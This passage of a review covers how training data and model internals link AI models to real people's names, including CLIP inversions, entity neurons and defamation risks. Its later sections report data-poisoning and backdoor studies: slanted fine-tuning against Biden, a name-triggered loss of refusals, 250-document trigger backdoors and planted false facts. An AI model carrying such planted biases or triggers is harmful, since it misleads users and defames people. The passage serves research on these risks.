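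Plain co-occurrence counts therefore predict much of what these models link to men or women. Girrbach and colleagues did not fit such a line for individual names, and doing so would probably be hard. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words co-occurred with non-white people often enough, and almost any one person's name appears much less often than non-white people do.

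### How many pictures a generator needs

Frequency has a clearer effect on whether an image generator can draw a particular person at all. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated the "imitation threshold", the number of training images at which a person or an art style becomes recognizable in a model's output. They compared different people within models that were already trained. The ideal experiment would train the same generator repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single person or style.

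They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles that appeared in the training data with widely varying frequency. To count a person's images, they collected those whose captions contained the name and used face recognition to compare them with up to ten reference photographs. Counting captions alone would have given too high a number, because on average the person or style appeared in only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned it.

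They then generated 1,000 images for each person or style, using five prompts with 200 random starting points each, and measured how closely these resembled the training images. They sorted the people by image count and used a standard algorithm to find the first point where the resemblance jumped.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
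| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarize these results as 200 to 600 images. That range fits the figures for faces, which run from 234 to 527, but three of the four figures for art in the table are below 200. So their conclusion that the models can't imitate anything with fewer than 200 training images doesn't hold for art.

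The method assumes that the people in a set are interchangeable, so that a politician with 300 pictures can stand in for any other politician with 300. It also assumes that nothing else that varies with the image count affects the resemblance, and that every picture counts equally.

Some of their results conflict with the equal weighting. Cacee Cobb had 706 training images, well over the threshold, but the model drew her poorly, perhaps because she was alone in only six of them. Politicians with fewer than 1,000 images had about twice as many solo pictures as comparable celebrities, which may be why the politicians' threshold is lower. Aliases also distorted the counts. The model seemed to draw the actress Thandiwe Newton well from only 172 images, fewer than the threshold, until the researchers searched for "Thandie Newton" and found 12,177 more.

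As a check, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgments agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. The threshold is better read as a range in which recognition becomes likely, and people below it are not necessarily protected.

These generators date from 2022, and Verma and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to others. Counting names in web captions may no longer be useful for generators trained on rewritten captions, such as i1. The threshold also concerns only likeness, not whether the model will sexualize the person it draws. Someone can still train an add-on on a few photographs of a person who falls below the threshold.

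### When a name becomes a token

When a model's training data are secret, its list of tokens gives indirect evidence of what the data contain. Developers usually build this list with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbors in a body of text into a new token. Common sequences merge early, so a token's position in the list roughly indicates how frequent it was in that text.

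Even first names rarely become single tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* checked nearly 500,000 first names against the token lists of 12 model families. Only 4,052 were single tokens in all of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a name's log frequency among Florida voters almost tripled its odds of being a single token in at least one list.

Zhang and colleagues examined the token list that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 and was still using for GPT-5 in August 2025. Twelve native speakers labeled the Chinese tokens of three or more characters. They classed 46.6% as pollution, mostly phrases from gambling sites (27.7%) and pornographic sites (13.2%). GPT-4's older list had no polluted tokens. One token on the GPT-4o list, at position 185,946, is the full name of a Japanese performer in pornographic films. The list contains very few other personal names in Chinese,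 one of which is Donald Trump's.

To turn a position into a frequency, the researchers built token lists from public collections, where they could count every token. On a plot of log frequency against log position, the points fell in a band with roughly straight edges, and they used the middle of the band as their estimate. In formula form,

frequency ≈ a × position^b

where b is negative. When they tried this on the Chinese part of mC4, a public collection, they estimated that 3.13% of the text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, so the method gave the right order of magnitude but overshot by almost half.

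For GPT-4o, they estimated that the performer's name made up 0.000085% of the text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention it, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of all the text. For these figures to fit together, the name's share on those pages must have been about 0.017%. If the true share were half that, the 0.5% estimate would double.

The paper's 0.5% estimate is a share of the Chinese training text, because the formula divides by the total for Chinese tokens. The introduction describes it this way, but the abstract refers to GPT-4o's training data without limiting it to Chinese. If Chinese made up a hypothetical 4% of all the training text, the pages would be 0.02% of the whole.

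The researchers checked their estimate by mixing pages about the performer into the Pile, a mostly English collection, at 0.5% of the total. Her name landed at position 181,497, close to the real one. Taken at face value, this result fits 0.5% of all the text, which would be far more than 0.5% of the Chinese part, so it can't confirm the estimate for the Chinese part.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appeared about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". Most of this difference seems to come from the tokens' lengths. The tokens' positions differ by only 1.4%, but the formula multiplies each token's frequency by its size in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which accounts for a factor of 2.5. The name was probably about as common as the greeting.

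A common name in the token list does not show that the finished model has learned much about the person. When asked to explain polluted tokens, GPT-4o was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 88.0% for normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4.1, from 2025, did little better, at 46.2% compared with 90.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam was in the first stage of training but not in later stages. OpenAI may also have built the token list from rawer text than it used to train the models.

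### How often a name appears, and in what company

The number of training documents that mention a person is separate from the share of them that are demeaning. Suppose a film star appears in a million documents, of which 2%, or 20,000, are demeaning. A teacher appears in ten, of which four repeat a false rumor. The teacher has far fewer demeaning documents, but the share is 20 times as high. A model has ample opportunity to learn both the demeaning material about the star and the other 98%, which competes with it, but it may learn nothing about the teacher. Experiments that plant documents in training data are needed to find out how many it takes for a model to learn about a person.

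This suggests that well-known people are harmed mainly because a high share of the training data about them is demeaning, while little-known people are harmed because the data about them are sparse, which leads models to fabricate claims and confuse them with namesakes.

There is good evidence that sparse data cause errors. Nishida and colleagues asked 13 models for facts such as a person's occupation or birthplace, using different forms of the same name. In all ten models whose training data they could search, accuracy rose with the logarithm of how often the person or thing appeared. Accuracy also depended on the form of the name. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly called David Guetta a DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his alias, Jack Back. Small spelling changes did less damage than aliases and abbreviations. None of the 13 models, which included GPT-4o-mini and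 Qwen 3, was fully consistent across different forms of a name.

The theoretical reason is the one Kalai and colleagues give for errors about birthdays that appear only once in the training text. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examines a related result, in which the rate of false statements depends mainly on the share of facts that occur exactly once and on how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. A model whose probabilities match well must give some probability to facts missing from its training text, so some of what it produces will be false.

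However, this work measures errors about facts such as birthplaces. The simple view depends on models filling gaps in their knowledge with something demeaning, and none of these studies measures how often that happens. The people tested are also not very obscure. Nishida and colleagues used only people whose Wikipedia pages had been viewed in the past year. They removed people who shared a name, which kept the answers unambiguous but excluded those most at risk of being confused with a namesake.

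If a private person appears in ten documents and a famous namesake appears in 100,000, then 99.99% of the documents containing that name are about the famous person. The share of demeaning text that matters for the private person is therefore the share in text about the namesake. Wang and Song found that models link even slightly altered names to celebrities, which is consistent with this.

The evidence is much weaker for the other half of the view, that a large share of the material about well-known people is demeaning. None of the audits described here took a list of people and measured what share of the text or captions about each was demeaning. The closest is a small check by Zhang and colleagues, who classed the performer's name as adult content because three of the first five unfiltered Google results for it were pornographic sites, whereas all the results for Trump's Chinese name were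 ordinary news. Both people are famous, so the difference comes from their work. Pornographic results for a performer largely reflect her job and don't show how often the web sexualizes singers or politicians.

The reported cases don't show a clear pattern by fame either. Bernklau was a regional reporter, yet if Thorne is right, the false claims about him came from the words that often appeared near his name. Turley and Blackburn were nationally known, and models still fabricated accusations against them when prompts asked for accusations or suggested one. Plenty of true text about a person in the training data evidently doesn't prevent fabrication.

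Fame may even make some errors more likely. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often the names of 215 countries and territories appear in the training text of the open model OLMo 2. Larger countries tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62), so a model can answer many questions about size by choosing the more frequent name. If models use the same shortcut when asked to name a law professor involved in a scandal, they would be most likely to falsely name professors who appear often in the training text. Nobody seems to have tested this on people.

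For images, the risk depends more clearly on fame. The generators that Verma and colleagues tested usually needed a few hundred training pictures of someone to draw a recognizable face, so the risk that such a model sexualizes a real likeness from a name alone falls mostly on well-known people. For others, the likeness has to come from a photograph or an add-on.

An audit could answer this question for text. Researchers would choose people who appear at different frequencies, from rare to very common, in an open collection such as OLMo 2's. They would then draw a random sample of passages about each person and label the demeaning ones by hand. The samples would have to be large. If three of 300 passages were demeaning, the estimated share would be 1%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%. If someone appeared in only ten passages, researchers could count the demeaning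 ones but could not say much about the share to expect elsewhere. They would have to pool many little-known people and report a group average.

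## What inspection of model internals shows

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for what it learned about a person, while counts of names in training data show only what it could have learned. They can work backward from a name to the content the model links with it, or find the parts of the network that respond to a particular person. Most of this work concerns small models with public weights, because outsiders don't have access to the weights of large commercial models.

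### Working backward from a name to an image

CLIP compares images with text but doesn't generate images. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) produced images from it using model inversion, which searches for the image that CLIP matches most closely with a given text. Their study is still the most direct evidence that a model can associate a name alone with sexual content.

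The search starts with an image x of random noise and changes its pixels, step by step, to maximize

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α · TV(x) − β · ‖x‖₁

T(p) is CLIP's embedding of the text p, in this case a name, and V(A(x)) is its embedding of the altered image. The cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. A is a random alteration, such as a rotation or a color shift, that changes at every step so that the picture has to match the name in many versions. The other two terms are the regularization, which keeps the picture from becoming noise. TV, or total variation, sums the differences between neighboring pixels, and ‖x‖₁ sums the absolute pixel values. After 3,400 steps, the result is a picture 224 pixels wide in which the celebrity is often recognizable.

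Kazemi and colleagues made 100 such images for each of nine performers' names, using only the name as the prompt, and ran them through Stable Diffusion's safety checker, an NSFW classifier. They repeated this with three models of the same design: OpenAI's original CLIP and two models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. One OpenCLIP model was trained on LAION-2B and the other on LAION-400M. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that the checker flagged, with averages added.

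| Name | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | OpenCLIP, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakota Johnson | 94 | 53 | 43 |
| Jennifer Lopez | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Demi Lovato | 80 | 29 | 11 |
| Zendaya | 60 | 20 | 7 |
| Jennifer Aniston | 9 | 50 | 6 |
| *Average of these five* | *66* | *37* | *17* |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Johnny Depp | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Brad Pitt | 9 | 19 | 25 |
| George Clooney | 7 | 3 | 2 |
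| *Average of these four* | *14* | *11* | *11* |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for two of the three gaps, even with only nine names. There are 126 ways to pick four of the nine names and call them the actors. In OpenAI's model, only four of those groupings give a gap as large as the real one. In the LAION-400M model, only the real grouping does, because every actress or singer has a higher count than every actor. In the LAION-2B model, 35 of the 126 groupings give a gap at least as large as the real one. That gap is due entirely to one actress, since the other four women average 11, the same as the actors. This calculation assumes that the nine names are a fair sample, and it is much weaker evidence if the researchers chose names that had already produced striking images.

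In the second test, which used no images, Kazemi and colleagues compared the embedding of a name with the embeddings of 11,913 words and listed the closest words. The list for one actress contained many sexual words, while the lists for two male actors contained few. They also found several sexual words among the 200 closest to the embedding of a photograph of the same actress.

Finding a few profanities, insults or words for body parts near one name, as in that last result, reveals little until someone counts them for many other names too. The 11,913 words consist of 10,000 common English words plus lists of these terms, so about 16% come from the added lists. A random draw of 200 would include about 32 of them.

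### The role of the training data

OpenAI has never released the data used to train its CLIP model. Kazemi and colleagues infer from the inversions that the data contain a lot of sexual material, and they call for more careful curation. Their comparison of three models with the same design shows that training affects the counts. The count for Jennifer Lopez's name is 88 with OpenAI's data and 19 with LAION-2B, while the count for Jennifer Aniston's is 9 with OpenAI's data and 50 with LAION-400M.

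It is harder to tell which property of the data made the difference. The audit by Birhane and her co-authors found a slightly higher share of hateful captions in LAION-2B than in LAION-400M, so LAION-2B was not cleaner by every measure. It was several times larger, so ordinary pictures of the performers may have diluted the sexual ones. The developers may also have used different training settings. The study doesn't count how often each of the nine names appears with a sexual image, though anyone with the two public lists could. Even that count might miss part of the cause, because, as Girrbach and colleagues point out, associations can also spread indirectly through words that share captions.

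Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, testing 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether a model's embeddings place one group, such as young people, closer to pleasant words and images than another, such as old people. The choice of dataset predicted the result better than any other factor they examined, and the model's architecture had little effect.

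Developers often filter image-caption pairs to make the trained model more accurate, and some use another neural network to choose which pairs to keep. Ghate and colleagues also found that models trained on data filtered this way tended to show stronger bias. In one case, filtering raised the effect size by about 0.6, and they count 0.2 as a notable effect. Their tests cover groups and pleasantness, so they don't show how such filters affect sexual content linked with one person's name. But a developer who wants to prevent that link would evidently have to filter for it specifically.

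CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs, could serve as a control because, according to Ghate and colleagues, its makers removed names from the captions. A CLIP model trained only on CC12M should have little to link with a performer's name, so a high count of flagged images would suggest a fault in the method. Kazemi and colleagues inverted a CC12M model, but only to compare image quality, which was poor.

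### Missing controls

The most serious gap in the inversion study is its lack of control names. Its prompt "A successful female student in university" produced many images with partial nudity, and Wagner and Cetinic saw something similar when they gave image generators the single word "woman". Some of the flagged images for the actresses and singers may therefore reflect what CLIP links with women in general.

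The counts in OpenAI's model range from 9 to 94. A general link can't easily explain that spread, because it should raise all five counts by a similar amount. The spread is the study's best evidence for associations with individual names, but it has other possible explanations. The actress with the highest count starred in a series of erotic films, so CLIP may have learned about her roles. The name with the lowest count is misspelled "Jennifer Anniston" in the published table, and if the prompt had the same misspelling, it may have weakened the match with her pictures. First names could also contribute. A better test would include invented women's names, the same first names with other surnames, and actresses of similar fame who have made no erotic films.

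Some flagged images had nothing to do with people. "A beautiful landscape" produced flagged images in all three attempts, although none of the 20 words nearest to that prompt was sexual. The safety checker may be wrongly flagging some images. It relies on a CLIP model from OpenAI, and the search produces pictures designed to score highly on CLIP, so the two may share quirks. This could inflate all the counts, perhaps especially those for OpenAI's own model. It would explain the gap between women and men only if the checker also flagged pictures of women more readily.

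CLIP also captures little of how the words in a caption relate to each other. When Kazemi and colleagues inverted CLIP using the caption "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the resulting image showed a big kitten chasing a small dog. A caption about an actress suing over fake nude pictures could presumably tie her name to nudity just as an actual nude picture would.

An inverted image also does not show what an image generator would draw, because a separately trained network makes the generator's pictures. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that what they found may not appear when people use CLIP in the normal way. To test whether the findings carry over to image generators, someone would have to give a generator the same nine names, along with control names, and count the flagged images.

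No one seems to have repeated the test on encoders from 2025 or 2026. It wouldn't work on all of them, because it needs an image encoder that shares an embedding space with the text encoder. T5 and the general language models that now guide many generators don't come with one.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a finer tool for studying CLIP itself, splitting its embeddings into separate concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. In photographs of celebrities, the concepts for beards, blond hair and glasses were each linked to the gender a CLIP-based classifier chose, and changing them altered its predictions. The same approach could measure how strongly a name activates a concept for nudity, without generating pictures or relying on the safety checker.

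### Neurons that respond to one person

A neuron in a network outputs one number, which is high when the input contains whatever the neuron has come to detect. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the image half of four CLIP models and found neurons that each respond to a particular public figure. Such a neuron responds to photographs and drawings of the person and to pictures of their written name.

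Goh and colleagues' main example is a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labeled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and more than 90% of those that activated it most strongly were related to him. Pictures of his colleagues Mike Pence and Steve Bannon and of his campaign hats activated it more weakly, while photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed it below its normal level. They describe such neurons as "a landscape of person-associations", with the person as the highest peak.

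So CLIP's representation of a person includes what appears alongside that person in the training data. Goh and colleagues also mention a "toxic" neuron that responds to both hate speech and sexual content. A simple check for a demeaning association would be to measure how strongly photographs of a given person activate this neuron, compared with photographs of similar people.

CLIP represents most people through combinations of neurons that also respond to other things, rather than through a dedicated neuron. Jennifer Aniston, for instance, activates a neuron for the television series *Friends*. Chance partly determines who gets a dedicated neuron, but how often a person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them also seem to matter. The researchers suspect that data from 2016 instead of 2019 would have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton as well.

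Language models have something similar, at least for famous names. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells" in seven open models, using 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. They gave each model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They then ranked the neurons by

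S = (average activation)² / (standard deviation)

with activations measured relative to neutral text. The neuron at the top responds strongly to the name whatever the rest of the phrase is about.

The clearest results came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers reversed and tripled the output of its neuron for Barack Obama, the model's recall of facts about him fell to about 12% of normal, while its recall of facts about Trump barely changed. In all, 131 of the 200 neurons passed this test, including 26 of the 48 for people, a category that in the paper also includes figures such as Thor.

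The researchers next replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the neuron artificially. The right answer was then among Qwen2.5-7B's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for a different person or thing. They chose the best strength for each neuron separately, which makes the result look somewhat better than a single fixed strength would. The effects were weaker and less consistent in models from other families.

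A neuron of this kind gives access to everything the model has stored about a person, true or false. If an investigator switches the neuron off and an accusation against that person disappears while accusations against other people remain, the accusation probably came from that stored information. But the method works best for famous people, and even then it can confuse identities. The top neuron for Helen of Troy was also the top neuron for the city of Troy, perhaps because both names end in the same word. The method could likewise confuse a private person with a celebrity who has the same surname.

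### How a model registers that it knows a name

Before a language model answers a question about someone, it has to determine in some way whether it has information about that person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that track this in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A model's internal state is a list of numbers, and a feature is a direction in the space of such lists. The researchers found these features with sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

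They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored every feature:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Swapping the two shares gives the score for features that signal an unknown name. The best features of both kinds worked for all four types of subject and appeared in the middle layers of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature and "Michael Joordan" the unknown-name feature. Misspellings had far less effect on the commercial models that Wang and Song tested.

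Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's answers by adding them to its internal state, a technique called steering, on 100 questions about unknown subjects. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature from the weights, it declined much less often. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model fabricate an answer. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented facts about him when the known-name feature was turned up.

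The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Parts of the network called attention heads carry facts from a name to the place where the model forms its answer. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature, these heads gave less weight to the name, even for people about whom the model could normally recall facts. Steering required a very large signal, about twice the normal size of the internal state, and had less effect in the larger models, so the features are only part of the mechanism.

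### From false recognition to an invented biography

A model can recognize a person's name and still lack the fact that the user wants. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that familiar names switch off can fail in this way without any steering. In 2025, researchers asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its features for known names were weakly active, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less well-known researcher.

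*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) offers an explanation for why models' made-up answers sound believable. For some relations, such as the one between a star and its constellation, a model can get from any subject to an answer by roughly the same simple calculation, even if the subject doesn't exist. The researchers asked models about invented subjects across 15 relations and counted any definite answer as a fabrication. The more closely a relation fit this pattern, the more likely models were to fabricate, and the more often the answer was of the right kind.

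A model could fabricate a biography in the same way, supplying an ordinary birthplace and career when it has learned only the person's name. If the user asks what the person was convicted of, the kind of answer that fits the question is a crime. It is not known whether "was accused of" is one of the relations that make fabrication easy. If it is, that would help explain why Gemma added a trooper and a campaign to its false accusation against Senator Blackburn, but no published study has traced that answer through the model's weights.

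*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a version of the idea that the most recognizable people are the most likely to appear in false answers, using questions that had one right and one wrong scientist as candidates. Errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others for one GPT setting, and 17.4% and 34.2% for one Claude setting. The paper concludes that the models were following specific links between a person and, say, an institution or a prize, even when the question ruled that person out. If the same holds for accusations, a law professor known for writing about harassment would be at more risk of a false accusation than someone who is merely famous. This would resemble the cases of Bernklau and Hood, who were falsely described as guilty of crimes they had a real connection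 to.

Some errors may be recognizable from a model's internal features. *HalluSAE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to identify 100 features that help predict whether an answer is fabricated, and found that a few correspond to specific mistakes. One corresponds to confusion between two entities, which causes namesake errors. A developer could in principle monitor that feature while the model answers questions about people.

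Such a monitor would have to account for how the prompt affects the model's internal signals. Anthropic's interpretability research on a Claude model, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, found that asking the model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features, even on a question it could otherwise answer. So a model may have stored information about a person even if its recognition signal is inactive in one conversation.

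Gemma 2 is in the same family as the model that produced the false claim about Blackburn, and its sparse autoencoders are public. A researcher running a name-swap test on Gemma 2 could also check whether the known-name feature is more active for Blackburn's name than for the control names. If turning that feature down made the model decline to answer, false recognition would be a likely cause.

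## Experiments that plant an association in training data

Counting names in training data and inspecting a model's internals both reveal only correlations. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 20% to 40% of language models' wrong answers co-occurred with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did, and that 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one. Either co-occurrence or popularity could therefore have caused the errors.

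To test whether training text causes a model to link a name with some content, researchers can train two copies of the model in the same way, except that only one copy's training text makes that link. If only that copy then produces the content, the text caused it.

The second copy is necessary because extra training changes a model whatever the text contains. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.39 points. A copy trained on the true capitals scored only 0.31 points higher than the one trained on false statements, so the falsehoods caused little of the drop.

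Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model on a fairly small set of texts. When the altered text simulates an attack, researchers call it data poisoning.

### Turning a model against a named person

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tested whether slanted training examples could change how a model writes about Joe Biden. They used Alpaca 7B, a small model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions paired with answers. They replaced 520 of these pairs, or 1%, with requests about Biden and answers that leaned against him. They then gave the retrained model 200 new requests about him and had ChatGPT rate the tone of each answer.

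The original model gave no negative answers about Biden, while 44.5% of the retrained model's answers were negative. The share was only 0.5% for a control model trained on the same requests with ordinary answers, so the slant caused the increase, not the extra text about Biden. Training on 52 slanted examples raised the share to 40%, and training on 26 raised it to 26%. Using more than 520 had no further effect, probably because some requests, such as one for Biden's achievements, leave little room for criticism.

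With the same share of slanted examples, negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model's view of a topic is easier to override when its earlier training included little text about it. If so, it may be easier to make a model answer negatively about a little-known person than about a president, but they didn't test this.

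Newer models are also susceptible. *Propaganda AI* (2025) used 100 negative question-and-answer pairs to produce a stable negative stance toward another public figure. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on negative text about Elon Musk. Between 55% and 100% of their answers that discussed him were negative, with no clear trend by size. On prompts about other subjects, the rate was 3% at most. The 3% figure doesn't show how negative the models were about Musk before fine-tuning, so Yan's comparison is stronger evidence that the training caused the negativity.

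A planted link can also spread to other names. In a separate ToxScreen test, Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt mentioned Biden. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama then had the same effect in up to 97% of cases. Yan and colleagues, however, found little spread to related topics. When a link does spread, a name-swap test that uses similar politicians as controls will understate the association.

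Both studies measured tone, and a negative answer can be a fair opinion. Neither counted false statements about the person.

### How few documents can change a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents it takes to change a model during pretraining (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger string. They then checked whether the string made the finished model write gibberish, but did not test claims about people.

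At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. In smaller tests, altered examples made a model switch from English to German or comply with requests it should refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of altered examples, not on their share of the training data.

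The number of pages of rumor needed to make a model repeat a false accusation could differ from 250. A trigger string presumably appears in almost no other documents, so the model has almost no other examples of what follows it, whereas a politician's name appears in many. A private person's name is more like the trigger string in this respect. But to repeat a rumor, a model has to learn a specific claim, which may take more or fewer documents than learning to produce gibberish.

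### Planting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Plausible falsehoods, the group that includes the one about Johnson, mostly persisted, while claims that contradicted basic science persisted less often. Letting another model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is therefore a poor check on an accusation. Inspecting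 the model's internal representations may not help either. In a smaller model, a method that used them to distinguish planted falsehoods from true statements missed three of five false claims about recent events.

A planted fact can also come up in answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues had to take precautions in training to prevent this. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found a similar effect with a set of 1,320 texts.

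Tian and Rizoiu used a real rumor from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained one set of models on the posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

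The models trained on the posts falsely reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on corrected text and one for those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven of the false answers gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of them.

Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When passages combined the correct number, 24, with the false phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers falsely reported arrests. When passages combined the same phrase with 183, 66.7% did. Passages that described charges never led to false reports of arrests, whichever number they gave. The contrast is large, although there were only 12 answers for each version. The version with 24 and "arrests for arson" comes close to a role error, because the number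 of people is right but what happened to them is wrong. These passages didn't name any individual.

### Learning a fact or only a pairing

A model can complete a sentence correctly without having learned what the sentence means. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. They then calculated a negation ratio:

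P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should be much more likely to produce "Copperton" after "is" than after "is not", giving a ratio well above 1. After training on plain statements of the facts, each in ten wordings, the ratio was close to 1. The models strongly preferred Copperton to other cities but were about as likely to produce it after "is not" as after "is", so they had learned that the words go together without learning how they are related.

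A second set of texts stated the same facts indirectly. To illustrate with real places, such a text might assign a color to each of London, Paris and Rome, then say that the capital of France has the color green. All three cities appear with France equally often, so co-occurrence alone no longer identifies the capital. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after each kind of training.

| Task | Plain statements | Indirect texts |
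|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question that combines two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A simple question can't distinguish the two kinds of learning. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap in newer models. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. But when a program used a model's yes-or-no answers to choose one of eight cities, it picked the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. For some other facts, the model preferred the true capital in the direct comparison, but its yes-or-no answers still pushed the choice toward the false one. A model's answer to a direct question about a person may therefore be a poor predictor of how it uses the same claim in another task, such as assessing a job applicant.

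A model that learns to link a name with a crime, but not the person's role in it, may default to the most common role. This could produce errors such as the one about Bernklau, if that error came from Copilot's weights.

Experiments with artificial data show a similar preference for what is common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different correct endings. One statement in each pair was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The models often gave the common ending where the rare one was correct, although the training data contained no errors. The relative error rate R followed

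R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is how many times as common the first statement was, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore added the same amount to the error rate. Namesake errors could arise in the same way. But these statements consisted of random tokens, so the formula can't predict error rates for real people.

Models do not always make role errors, however. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on passages about charges never misreported the charges as arrests. For a more direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on a hundred reports of fraud trials with the byline of the invented reporter Odile Tarnbrook, and another copy on the same reports with a different byline. If only the first copy falsely called her a fraudster, the byline would have caused the error.

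### Recall in one direction only

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to produce "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities. Thirty facts began with the name ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and 30 with the description, and each fact had 30 paraphrases.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
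|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the order was reversed, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%.

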